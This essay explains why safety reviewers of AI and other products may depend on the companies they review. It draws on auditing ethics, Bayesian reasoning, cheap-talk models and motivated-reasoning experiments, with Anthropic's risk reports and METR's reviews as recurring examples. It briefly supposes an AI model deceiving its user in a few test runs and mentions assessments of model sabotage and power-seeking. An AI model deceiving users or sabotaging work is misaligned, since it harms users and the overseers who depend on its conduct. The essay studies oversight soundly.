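# Why safety reviewers depend on the companies they review: fear of dismissal, personal ties and financial stakes

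## What makes a safety reviewer dependent

A safety assessment is a reasoned judgement, usually written, of how dangerous a product or system is and whether its safeguards are sufficient. Aircraft makers produce them before a new model carries passengers, drug companies before a drug goes on sale, and AI companies before or soon after they release a model. Employees of the company that wants to sell the product usually write the assessment. Many fields therefore add a reviewer, a person or team that checks the assessment and gives a verdict on it. How much that verdict can be trusted depends partly on the reviewer's skill, how much the reviewer gets to see, and how the verdict could affect the reviewer. Someone who could lose a job, damage a friendship or lower the price of shares they own by objecting has reasons to approve that are unrelated to safety.

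### Authors, reviewers and the people who rely on them

In engineering, risk usually means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, describe safety engineering as a loop in which a team evaluates a product's risks, chooses measures to reduce them, perhaps changes the product, and repeats the process until it decides for or against release. In their view, the hardest step for general-purpose AI is the one that combines technical judgement with moral judgement about what society will accept. In older fields, an engineer can often look up a threshold in an approved standard. No such threshold exists for the most advanced AI, so a reviewer has to weigh an argument, which leaves more room for outside influence than checking a number does.

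Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it sets out the dangers of its models and argues that they are acceptable. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's own specialists draft the report and colleagues comment on any weak methods or gaps in the analysis. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for release. They send the decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to a separate trust that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must approve the report themselves when its case rests heavily on the claim that other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway. Employees and the public also rely on the result, and Anthropic wants both groups to give weight to outside reviewers' judgements.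 Few of these people could redo the analysis, so they have to rely on the reviewer's verdict.

An internal reviewer works for the company whose assessment is under review. An outside reviewer works for another body, even if the company pays for the review or chooses it. Writers on auditing define the distinction differently. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, calls an audit external if the auditor does not belong to the organisation. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, also count auditors with a contractual relationship to the company as internal, so a consultant hired for one job is internal for that job. Schuett notes that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, can be classed as either internal or external. Defining the distinction by membership is useful because it separates who employs the reviewer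 from who pays for the review, and these can influence a verdict in different ways.

A reviewer called "independent" may still work for the company. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, by a co-author of a 2025 Anthropic risk report, uses the word for both an in-house team, which was separate from the people who wrote the report, and METR, which was separate from the company and had no financial relationship with it.

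Companies can also place an internal reviewer further from the people under review. In the Three Lines Model, a common way to divide up risk management, the first line runs the business and is responsible for its risks, and the second advises and challenges the first. The third line, internal audit, answers to the board rather than to senior management. Schuett recommends this arrangement for AI developers but warns that senior management can still capture an internal audit team.

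### The counterfactual test

A safety reviewer is dependent to the extent that their verdict would change if its consequences for them changed but the evidence stayed the same.

A little notation makes the degree explicit. Let A(e, c) be the probability that a reviewer approves an assessment when the evidence is e and the personal consequences of the verdict are c. Let c₀ be a situation in which approval and refusal leave the reviewer equally well off. Then the reviewer's dependence, for that evidence and those consequences, is the gap

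A(e, c) − A(e, c₀).

Suppose a reviewer with nothing at stake would approve a certain borderline assessment 30% of the time, but would approve it 70% of the time if refusing meant losing the job. The threat of dismissal then raises the chance of approval by 40 percentage points. In this comparison, the evidence e must include everything the reviewer could have found, because a reviewer with something to lose may also look less hard.

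The gap can be negative, because a reviewer who builds a reputation on catching faults may reject an assessment that an indifferent reviewer would pass. Anthropic looks for outside reviewers with "reputational and other incentives" to be candid, rather than reviewers with no incentives. Such a reviewer may still be dependent by the counterfactual test, but most readers of a safety review would mind this kind of dependence less.

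Verdicts can also be wrong for reasons other than dependence, and the test helps to tell these apart. An incompetent reviewer would miss the fault even with a guaranteed job and no shares in the company, so rules about stakes would not help. *Independence and Competence?* (2006), a study of how British and American regulators responded to the collapse of the energy company Enron, found that they focused mostly on auditors' independence and much less on their competence.

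Lack of access is a separate problem from dependence. A reviewer who sees only a redacted report may wrongly approve it even without caring about the outcome. For its review of the 2025 risk report, METR (2025) received an unredacted copy, a draft of the in-house team's review, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Without this access, METR might have reached a worse verdict, but it would not have been more dependent on the company. Reviewers with more access are often less independent, since the people who see most of a company's evidence tend to be its own staff.

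Honest disagreement can look like dependence to the losing side. METR (2026) reviewed the part of a later Anthropic report which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from the company's models automating research and development. METR agreed with that conclusion but said the report's evidence did not establish it. Among other things, the report relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". Two careful people could disagree about how much such a survey proves, whatever they stood to gain or lose from the verdict. Agreement doesn't show whether reviewers are independent either. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) records that both the in-house reviewers and METR endorsed its assessment of the level of risk while doubting parts of its argument, which is as consistent with two independent reviews as with one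 independent review and one dependent one.

Suppressing a reviewer's findings is also different from making the reviewer dependent. Raji and colleagues cite reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Researchers whose warnings are suppressed have not changed their conclusions to suit the company, though their readers are still badly served. Dependence begins if the next researcher sees what happened and softens their own findings, as some may.

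### Where the influence gets in

The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo gave the standard starting point in 1981. She defined audit quality as the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, list this as one of the two most cited definitions in the field. As a formula,

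P(discover and report) = P(discover) × P(report, given discovery).

The formula multiplies the share of breaches an auditor finds by the share of those they report. An auditor who finds 90 per cent of breaches and reports half of them therefore scores 45 per cent, the same as one who finds half and reports 90 per cent of them. Skill alone is not enough for a good audit. On a simple reading, discovery measures competence and reporting measures independence.

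Dependence can affect whether a safety reviewer finds a problem, because discovery takes effort and the reviewer chooses where to spend it. A reviewer who would rather not find a problem can run the tests that the company suggests, accept the first reassuring explanation, or stop when the deadline comes. Raji and colleagues note that critics have faulted Twitter, Facebook and the hiring-software firm HireVue for concentrating their audits on fairness while drawing attention away from privacy, misinformation and whether the product worked. Dependence may not explain that focus, since fairness was also easier to measure, but the example shows how much the choice of question affects an audit's result.

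Between finding something and reporting it, a safety reviewer also has to decide what the finding amounts to. Suppose an AI model deceives its user in three test runs out of a thousand. One reviewer calls this a stray anomaly, another an unexplained failure that should hold up release, and both can defend the choice. DeAngelo's definition takes it for granted that a breach is recognisable as a breach once the auditor has found it. Where there is no agreed threshold, judgement deserves a factor of its own:

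P(find) × P(judge serious, given found) × P(report, given judged serious).

When writing the report, a reviewer can play down a serious concern without hiding it outright, by moving it from the summary to an appendix or turning it into a recommendation for next time.

Small changes in a reviewer's judgement can combine to make a fault much less likely to be reported. Suppose a reviewer with nothing at stake finds a given fault with probability 0.8, judges it serious with probability 0.9 and reports it with probability 0.95. The chance that a reader hears of the fault is about 68 per cent. If dependence on the company lowers each probability by ten percentage points, that chance falls to about 48 per cent. These numbers are invented, but small reductions compound in the same way with other numbers. A reviewer can therefore become much less useful as a check without doing anything at any single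 step that a colleague would call dishonest.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

A reader can't test whether a reviewer would have reached a different verdict without, for example, shares in the company, because the reviewer gave only one verdict under one set of consequences. Researchers can learn how far stakes move verdicts on average by comparing groups of reviewers with different stakes or by running experiments with volunteers, but the reader of a single report must judge from the reviewer's circumstances.

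Accountants expect auditors to be independent both in fact and in appearance. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), which writes an international code of ethics for the profession, calls independence in fact "independence of mind" and defines it as the ability to reach a conclusion unaffected by influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that "a reasonable and informed third party" would probably conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had suffered.

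The third party in IESBA's definition is an impartial person, not necessarily an accountant, who knows enough to evaluate the work and weighs every relevant fact that the auditor knew or should have known. Appearance in this sense is a judgement about evidence of influence. That judgement can still be wrong about an individual, since an honest reviewer may look compromised and one with no visible stake may be protecting a friend nobody knows about.

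### The accountants' list of threats

IESBA sorts threats to an accountant's judgement into five categories, three of which correspond to the main sources of dependence in safety review.

Fear of dismissal is an intimidation threat, the threat that "actual or perceived pressures" will deter someone from acting objectively. One of the code's examples for accountants who work inside companies is an accountant who faces dismissal or replacement over a disagreement about how to report financial information. The definition includes perceived pressures, and a reviewer who expects to lose the job may hold back even if no manager has said anything.

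Personal ties create a familiarity threat, the risk that a long or close relationship will make someone too sympathetic to a client or employer, or too accepting of their work. Examples include having a close relative whose decisions affect the accounts, or just a long association with the people who make business decisions. Friendship among colleagues falls between these two examples.

Equity (shares in the company, or rights to receive or buy them) falls under self-interest, the threat that a financial or other interest will sway judgement. The first two examples listed under this threat are holding a financial interest in one's employer and taking part in an incentive pay scheme.

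The two remaining categories are self-review and advocacy threats. A self-review threat arises when people must evaluate their own or a colleague's earlier work and are inclined to find it sound. An advocacy threat arises when people promote their employer's or client's position so strongly that they lose their objectivity.

The categories overlap. Dismissal, for example, also involves self-interest because the reviewer would lose income. But dismissal is a form of pressure that somebody has to decide to apply, so a company can promise not to use it. A fall in the share price after a damaging review requires no decision against the reviewer, so a promise of fair treatment can't prevent it. A reviewer with a personal tie values the relationship for its own sake and may protect it without any thought of career or money. IESBA recognizes that one circumstance can create several threats and tells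 accountants to consider their combined effect. This is sensible advice for an internal reviewer at an AI company who has a manager, old friends among the authors and substantial stock options.

Anthropic's conditions for outside reviewers address similar sources of dependence. The people conducting a review, and those above them in their own organisation, must have no financial interest in the company and no family, romantic or household ties with anyone there. The reviewing team also should not depend entirely on business from Anthropic and similar companies. The policy sets no such conditions for staff who comment internally on a risk report, and it could hardly do so, since they all depend on the company for a salary.

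### Two hard cases

A reviewer who holds a fortune in a company's shares may approve an assessment that they would have approved without the shares. That verdict is independent in fact, though not in appearance. The reviewer is still dependent if the shares would change other verdicts. Suppose the reviewer approves any system whose estimated chance of causing a disaster is below some limit, and the shares raise that limit from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. The reviewer would approve a system at 0.2 per cent with or without the shares, but would approve one at 2 per cent only because of them. Since the shares don't affect verdicts on systems far from the limit, a reviewer who sincerely reports that they made no difference last time may be right, but the report is poor evidence about the next borderline case.

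A reviewer might own no shares, have no friends among the authors and hold a job that nobody can take away, yet sign whatever the authors write because they have always seemed to know what they were doing. By the counterfactual test this reviewer is not dependent, because changing the consequences of the verdict would not change the verdict. The verdict is still worth even less than the shareholder's, because it is not based on the evidence, which the test does not cover. IESBA treats this fault as a failure of objectivity, listing "undue reliance on" other people alongside bias and conflicts of interest.

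A reviewer who defers to old colleagues may not know whether the cause is habit or attachment. Letting the reviewer disagree anonymously, without risking goodwill, could help tell them apart. If objections then appear, the reviewer was deferring to protect a relationship and was therefore dependent. If the reviewer still signs everything, the cause is habit. Selling shares and guaranteeing jobs will not help with that, and the company needs someone who will work through the test results without relying on the authors' summary.

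## What a dependent reviewer's approval is worth as evidence

People who can't redo a safety assessment can still treat the reviewer's verdict as evidence, much as a doctor uses a blood test. How much it should change their beliefs depends on how often such reviewers approve safe systems and how often they approve unsafe ones.

### One verdict

Suppose 1,000 systems come up for review and 100 of them are unsafe. Before any verdict, the chance that a given system is unsafe is 10%. An independent reviewer approves 90% of the safe systems and 20% of the unsafe ones. A dependent reviewer with the same skill approves 97% and 70%. The rates are illustrative, and they produce these counts:

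| Verdict | Safe systems (of 900) | Unsafe systems (of 100) | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewer approves | 810 | 20 | 2.4% |
| Dependent reviewer approves | 873 | 70 | 7.4% |
| Independent reviewer objects | 90 | 80 | 47% |
| Dependent reviewer objects | 27 | 30 | 53% |

An independent approval lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 2.4%. A dependent one lowers it only to about 7.4%.

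Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the same answers without the counting. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of safety after the verdict = odds before × P(verdict | safe) / P(verdict | unsafe)

Here P(verdict | safe) is the probability of that verdict if the system is safe. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strong the verdict is as evidence. For an independent approval it is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, which raises odds of safety of 9 to 1 to 40.5 to 1. For a dependent approval it is 0.97/0.7, or about 1.4, which raises the same odds only to about 12.5 to 1. If a reviewer approves everything, the ratio is exactly 1 and an approval does not change the odds.

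A reviewer's overall accuracy can hide this. In the table, the dependent reviewer gives the correct verdict on 903 systems and the independent reviewer on only 890, because most systems are safe and the dependent reviewer rarely rejects a safe one. A company could truthfully defend its dependent reviewer as the more accurate of the two, even though that reviewer approves 70 unsafe systems, compared with 20 for the independent reviewer.

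Long runs of approvals can also impress people more than they should. *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (2023) points out that evidence which comes out one-sided whatever the truth should not change a Bayesian's opinion. The paper argues that people are swayed anyway because they can process only so much information. They filter out weak evidence using habits that work well enough across many problems but leave them with mostly confirming evidence on some.

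### Verdicts against interest

An objection from the dependent reviewer raises the chance that a system is unsafe to about 53%, compared with 47% for an objection from the independent reviewer. The independent reviewer objects to 80% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a ratio of 8 to 1. The dependent reviewer objects to 30% and 3%, a ratio of 10 to 1. Someone who expects to suffer for objecting will stay silent in doubtful cases and speak up when the evidence is hard to explain away, so the objections they do make are better founded on average.

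Dependence makes a reviewer's objection stronger evidence only if the reviewer drops weak objections first. If the dependent reviewer dropped five objections in every eight at random, the objection rates would be 30% and 3.75%, and the ratio would still be 8 to 1. Dropping weak objections first seems likely when the penalty is the same for every objection, and less likely when the penalty grows with the seriousness of the finding. If a reviewer can safely complain about formatting, but not about a reason to cancel a release, the objections they raise will provide very little evidence.

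American law relies on a similar inference. Courts normally exclude hearsay, but *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence, allows some statements by people who are unavailable to testify. One kind is a statement so damaging to the speaker's money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In criminal cases, the rule requires further support for a statement that exposes the speaker to prosecution, so the drafters evidently did not think such damage was always enough to make a statement trustworthy.

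Investors and voters make similar allowances for bias. Lin and McNichols studied share recommendations by analysts whose bank was the lead underwriter, the main bank selling the company's new shares. Share prices fell more after these analysts said "Hold" than after unaffiliated analysts did, which suggests that investors took it to mean "Sell". Yet investors responded about equally to "Buy" from either group. In *Media Bias and Influence*, Knight and Chiang (2008) found that a newspaper's endorsement of a Democrat swayed voters less if the paper leaned left than if it was neutral or leaned right. Endorsements of Republicans likewise swayed voters less if the paper leaned right. Both results suggest that people can discount for bias when they know its direction, though neither shows that the investors or voters were right.

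Myers (1998) goes further in *When biased advice is a good thing*, arguing that leaders can sometimes learn more from a biased adviser than from a neutral one, because an unexpected warning from a policy's natural supporter is especially informative. But a dependent safety reviewer seldom gives such a warning. In the example, the dependent reviewer objects to 30 of the 100 unsafe systems and the independent reviewer to 80. A company that relied on the dependent reviewer would get slightly better warnings but miss 50 more dangerous systems.

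It can also be hard to tell which verdict goes against the reviewer's own interest. A company that shelves a product after its own safety tests gives up sales but may gain a useful reputation for caution. An outside reviewer who criticises a company may lose that company's business but gain a reputation for toughness. If the reputation is worth more to the reviewer than the business, the criticism deserves no extra weight as evidence.

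### When readers don't know the size of the bias

Readers seldom know which row of the table applies. Suppose they think a reviewer is equally likely to be independent or dependent. Averaging the earlier approval rates gives 93.5% for safe systems and 45% for unsafe ones, so an approval lowers the chance of danger to about 5.1%. If the reviewer is in fact independent, that is more than double the danger readers would see in an approved system if they knew so, and the reviewer can do little about their doubt. Appearing dependent therefore makes even an independent reviewer's approval less informative.

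A verdict is also evidence about whether the reviewer is independent. After one objection, the chance that the reviewer is independent rises from 50% to about 75%. After one approval, it falls slightly, to 47%. If the reviewer approves ten separate systems in a row, each with the same 10% chance of danger, it falls to about 22%, and an eleventh approval lowers the chance that the eleventh system is dangerous only from 10% to about 6.4%. An honest reviewer who happened to see ten safe systems would be unfairly distrusted. This also gives any reviewer a reason to object occasionally just to look independent, and readers who suspect this should trust objections less too.

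### Several approvals

If three independent reviewers approve the same system and their mistakes are unrelated, their likelihood ratios multiply to about 91 (4.5 × 4.5 × 4.5), and the chance of danger falls from 10% to about 0.12%. Approvals from three dependent reviewers with unrelated mistakes would lower it to about 4%, and it would take five such approvals to match one from an independent reviewer.

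Agreement between unreliable sources is useful evidence when their errors are independent. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning, describes a case where two witnesses agree, a third contradicts them, and all three are equally prone to lie. The right response is to believe each of the first two with 83% probability and the third with 76%.

Reviewers who share a source of dependence, such as three employees who own the same company's shares or answer to the same executive, will tend to approve the same unsafe systems. In the extreme case, that shared influence determines all three verdicts, so the second and third approvals add no evidence to the first. The chance that the system is dangerous then stays at 7.4%, no matter how many such colleagues approve it.

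Even a small chance of a shared failure can greatly weaken unanimous agreement as evidence. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculated this effect for witnesses at a police line-up in *Too good to be true*. Drawing on earlier experiments, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect about 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assumed that a few line-ups are so badly run that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are like this and the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. If one line-up in 10,000 is like this, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three, because so much agreement among such unreliable witnesses points to a fault in the line-up.

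The same calculation applies to several outside reviewers who all need the company's business. Suppose that one time in five, this need leads all of them to approve whatever they find, and that otherwise they behave like the independent reviewer. One approval then lowers the chance of danger to 4.2%. Three lower it to 2.8%, far above the 0.12% that three independent approvals would give. Ten leave it at 4.4%, which is worse than one. Each independent reviewer rejects a tenth of safe systems, so ten of them would all approve a safe system only about 35% of the time. Complete agreement therefore suggests that something other than the evidence produced it.

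An outside reviewer with no stake in the company therefore adds more to an internal team's review than a second internal team would, even if the outsider is no more skilled. The reviewers may still share evidence. METR had a draft of the in-house team's review when it wrote its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, so the two verdicts were not entirely independent. METR (2026) also noted that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. A reader who has already counted those weeks as evidence of safety should not count them again as part of METR's approval.

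### Crawford and Sobel's biased expert

The approval rates used so far were assumptions. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, used a biased expert's preferences to derive what the expert would report. In their model, a sender who knows something sends a message to a receiver, who must act on it. In safety review, the sender is the reviewer and the receiver is the person reading the review.

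An economics lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare works through the standard example. A system's safety, t, is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The reviewer sees t. The reader sees only the reviewer's message and chooses y, which here can stand for how freely to allow the system's use. The reader wants y to equal t and loses (y − t)². The reviewer wants y to exceed t by a bias b and loses (y − t − b)². The message itself adds nothing to the reviewer's loss, the reader cannot check it, and both sides know b.

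Full honesty can't last under these assumptions. If the reader believed every report, a reviewer with a bias of 0.1 who saw 0.5 would report 0.6 and get the decision they wanted. If the reader responded by subtracting 0.1, the reviewer would report 0.7. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing strategy alone, the reviewer in effect divides the scale into ranges and reveals only which range t falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and corrected them, so the theorem still holds.

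With two messages, "low" covers everything below a boundary t₁ and "high" everything above it. The reader answers each with the middle of its range, t₁/2 or (1 + t₁)/2. A reviewer who sees exactly t₁ must be indifferent between the two answers, so the decision that this reviewer wants, t₁ + b, has to lie halfway between them:

t₁ + b = ½ [t₁/2 + (1 + t₁)/2], which gives t₁ = ½ − 2b.

With a bias of 0.1, the boundary between "low" and "high" is 0.3. A reader who hears "low" chooses 0.15, the midpoint of 0 to 0.3, and a reader who hears "high" chooses 0.65, the midpoint of 0.3 to 1. If the boundary were 0.5, these choices would be 0.25 and 0.75. A reviewer who saw 0.45 would then want the reader to choose 0.55, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, and would say "high". The range for "high" has to widen until a reviewer just below the boundary no longer gains by saying "high".

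A third message is impossible at this bias. Each range must be longer than the one below it by 4b, here 0.4, so three ranges would have lengths x, x + 0.4 and x + 0.8. These add up to at least 1.2, but the scale is only 1 long. In general, k messages are possible only if the bias is below 1/(2k(k − 1)), which is about 0.083 for three messages and 0.25 for two. At a bias of 0.25 or above, the reviewer's report cannot inform the reader. At every level of bias, there is also an equilibrium in which the reader ignores the reviewer.

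The bias hurts the reviewer too. With no report, the reader's average squared error is about 0.083, and the two messages reduce it to about 0.031. The reviewer's average loss is then about 0.041, but it would be 0.01 if the reviewer could guarantee an exact report of t. The reviewer should therefore welcome a rule that made honest reports believable.

In this result, as in safety review, a biased expert's approval is vague and an objection is specific, because the favourable message covers 70% of the scale and the unfavourable one only 30%. But vague verdicts are not in themselves a sign of bias. METR, for example, grades the analytical rigour of each of Anthropic's claims on a scale with only three steps, but it also gives many pages of reasons that readers can examine.

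Laboratory tests support the model's main prediction but contradict some of the detail. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, paired subjects as senders and receivers and varied how far their interests differed. Senders passed on less information as the gap grew. At the largest gap, the theory predicts that messages will carry no information, but they still carried some. The true number could be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and it averaged 3.25 when a sender reported 5, so senders exaggerated. Some subjects always told the truth, and some always believed what they heard. The pattern showed no clear sign of fading over 31 rounds. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, found that most of this truth-telling was also the sender's best move, given what the sender expected the receiver to do. Honest reports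 in such games are therefore weak evidence that people will be honest when they expect honesty to hurt them.

The model fits real reviewers less well when it assumes that the expert calculates the best message in advance and that the reader knows the expert's bias exactly. Reviewers who have talked themselves into a favourable reading make no such calculation, and readers of a safety review can only guess at the bias. The model also assumes that the expert knows t without effort, so it leaves out reviewers who avoid finding it out. And real reviewers usually give evidence for their verdicts, which readers can partly check.

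*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an adviser who shares the leader's aims but knows less, a better informed adviser with a stronger bias, or both. A rise in the informed adviser's bias can make it best to drop the friendly adviser, because this keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias rises further, the leader does better to replace the informed adviser. Companies face a similar choice because internal reviewers often have better information and a larger stake, but no one has measured where the turning points would lie for them.

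### Judging the argument on its merits

Many people would object to judging a review by the reviewer's motives. They would say that an argument is sound or unsound whoever makes it, and that dismissing one because its author owns shares in the company is a familiar fallacy.

A reader who has all the evidence and can follow every step can judge a review on its merits, regardless of who wrote it. Once the reader knows what the reviewer knew, the verdict adds no information about the system, so its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 whether or not the reviewer was biased. A reader with less access can still judge parts of a review this way. For example, anyone can assess METR's complaint that a small staff survey is poor evidence about the limits of a model's abilities, and METR's finances have no bearing on whether the complaint is correct.

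Readers of a redacted report can't fully check the reasoning behind a reviewer's approval. METR saw five passages of the Opus 4.6 report that Anthropic withheld from the public, and it also received information in private letters. It had faulted the report for not explaining why the model had become more willing to help with AI safety research, but withdrew the criticism after Anthropic explained the cause privately. METR also downgraded a criticism about whether the model's training rewarded seeking power, after Anthropic shared further results. Readers know that Anthropic answered these criticisms, but not everything it said, so they have to rely on METR's judgement that the answers were good.

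METR marks where private information affected its opinions and reports that the redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four AI companies, has a similar statement at the front. Such statements help readers separate what they can check from what they must take on trust, though readers must take the statements themselves on trust too. Sometimes there is no outside review. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the trust that helps oversee Anthropic can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not asked for one.

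Even a review published in full can be sound in every sentence and still leave out the tests most likely to reveal problems. To notice this, a reader would need to know what else a reviewer with nothing at stake would have asked.

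## Deliberate shading and unnoticed bias

Crawford and Sobel's biased expert knows the truth and chooses how much of it to reveal. A safety reviewer can do the same, but can also write a sincere verdict that the reviewer's own interests have shaped. Suppose the evidence supports a 5% chance that a system will cause a disaster, and the company will release it only if the chance is below 2%. A reviewer who is afraid of losing the job might deliberately shade the verdict, concluding that the chance is 5% but writing 1%. Another reviewer with the same fear and the same evidence might be biased without noticing it, and write 1% because they believe it.

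Both reviewers are dependent if each would have written 5% instead of 1% with nothing at stake, and their approvals are of equally little use to a reader. If someone asked them for private estimates and paid them for accuracy, the reviewer who shaded the verdict would say 5%, while the one with an unnoticed bias would still say 1%. Shading happens when a reviewer reports a finding, whereas unnoticed bias acts earlier, while the reviewer is looking for problems and deciding how serious they are. Some cases fall in between. A reviewer who skips one more test because they suspect it would go badly hasn't hidden a finding, but isn't entirely innocent.

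### How a judgement moves

Psychologists call the process behind unnoticed bias motivated reasoning. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) proposes that people who want to be accurate rely on the beliefs and ways of thinking they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion rely on those they consider most likely to produce it. But according to the paper, they can reach that conclusion only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. Ambiguous evidence therefore leaves the most room for bias.

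*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) reviews research on how a stake in a conclusion biases judgment. People with such a stake concentrate on evidence that supports the conclusion. When they can't ignore evidence against it, they often examine that evidence more critically. Auditors who have taken in information from a client's point of view also tend to interpret ambiguous data in the client's favor.

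Uneven scrutiny can do a lot of damage even when each step looks reasonable. For example, a test might pass safe systems 90% of the time and unsafe ones 20% of the time. A reviewer accepts any pass at once, but after a failure suspects a technical fault and repeats the test, up to twice, until the system passes. Repeating a test after a surprising result is good practice, and the reviewer's only mistake is not repeating passes too. If the runs are independent, an unsafe system gets through about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³) and a safe one 99.9% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of an approval falls from 4.5 to about 2.

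Thinking harder may not prevent unnoticed bias. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the law professor Dan Kahan explains that people's goals can unconsciously steer slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, and that some studies have found this in expert scientists. Expertise may even make it easier to find a respectable reason to doubt an unwelcome result.

### Guessing a judge's award

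The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues studied this kind of bias with a mock lawsuit. They gave pairs of students the same 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One student played the motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. Before negotiating, each guessed how much a judge who had read the same file had awarded, and earned a small reward for a close guess. The judge had awarded $30,560. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that in the group's earlier experiments, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged almost twice the defendants'.

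*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a 1995 version of the experiment that varied only when the students learned their roles. Some learned them before reading the file, and others after reading it and making their guesses. Pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often. Since both groups had the same interests once they began to bargain, the difference suggests that a stake biases people while they are reading. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) likewise concludes that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. An internal reviewer is in the same position as the students who learned their roles first, because the reviewer knows who pays their salary before opening the safety assessment.

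*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs again settled less often when they knew their roles from the start, but the effect was much smaller, and with the new data a Bayesian analysis favoured a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful, which seems generous, since it gives some support to the direction of the original result but very little to its size. They also found that the way participants weighed the legal arguments in their own favour fully accounted for the effect of knowing the role, which fits the idea of selective evaluation.

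*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) provides stronger evidence. Over six semesters, 391 law students took part in a mock Supreme Court hearing about insider trading. Spamann randomly assigned them to argue for the government, argue for the defendant or act as a judge, and afterwards asked them who would win. Of those who had argued for the government, 50% predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued against it and 40% of the judges. Most students had known their role for no more than 40 minutes. The gap was about the same in a class that had known for five days.

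In the last two semesters, half the students first read a reminder that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers. The gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points among students who saw the reminder and 31 points among others who received their roles in class. These estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful effect of the reminder, but they give little reason to expect one.

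Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning", because the bias lasts after people give up the role and no longer have a reason to favour a side. They may have formed a coherent story and kept it. If so, a reviewer who sells shares in the company after finishing the analysis may still hold the opinion that owning them helped to form. But the students had just argued one side aloud, which nobody asks a safety reviewer to do, so the bias could be weaker in reviewers.

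### When accuracy pays

People who give a biased estimate could still be bargaining rather than saying what they believe. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) asked people for both their public and private estimates to tell the two apart. They put 112 people into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each side. Everyone read the same information about a company, and the advisers reported publicly on its value. Each adviser then gave a private estimate that only the experimenter would see. Advisers were told to be impartial and earned an extra $3 if this estimate was within $3 million of the $14 million value set by a panel of accounting and finance professors.

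The sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. If the advisers had only been shading their public reports, their private estimates should have been much closer together.

The experiment also compared three ways of paying advisers: a fixed $9, a share of their side's gains, or a small payment plus possible future business from the buyer or seller they advised. The pay scheme had no significant effect on the private estimates, and advisers with fixed pay were biased too. This doesn't show that money is harmless, because each combination of side and pay scheme had only about nine advisers, and the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Payments of a few dollars are also weak evidence of what a fortune in equity would do.

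In a second experiment of the same kind, with fixed pay for all advisers, the private estimates were $16.5 million and $11.3 million. Advisers could bet on their own accuracy, and 57% bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were. Those who got the value wrong seemed largely unaware of it.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman also tested 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. The auditors judged five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Those who read that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who read that an outside investor had hired them. When the auditors gave their own valuations, the difference between the groups was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. The auditors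 had reason to be on guard, because the consent form had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited Enron and shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

Participants in these experiments did not risk punishment for a dishonest answer, whereas a real auditor might. The advisers may also have kept their private estimates close to their public ones to avoid feeling like hypocrites. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman accept this possibility but point out that working professionals would have at least as much reason to be consistent. A reviewer who has defended a safety assessment in meetings for months may find it hard to reassess it in private.

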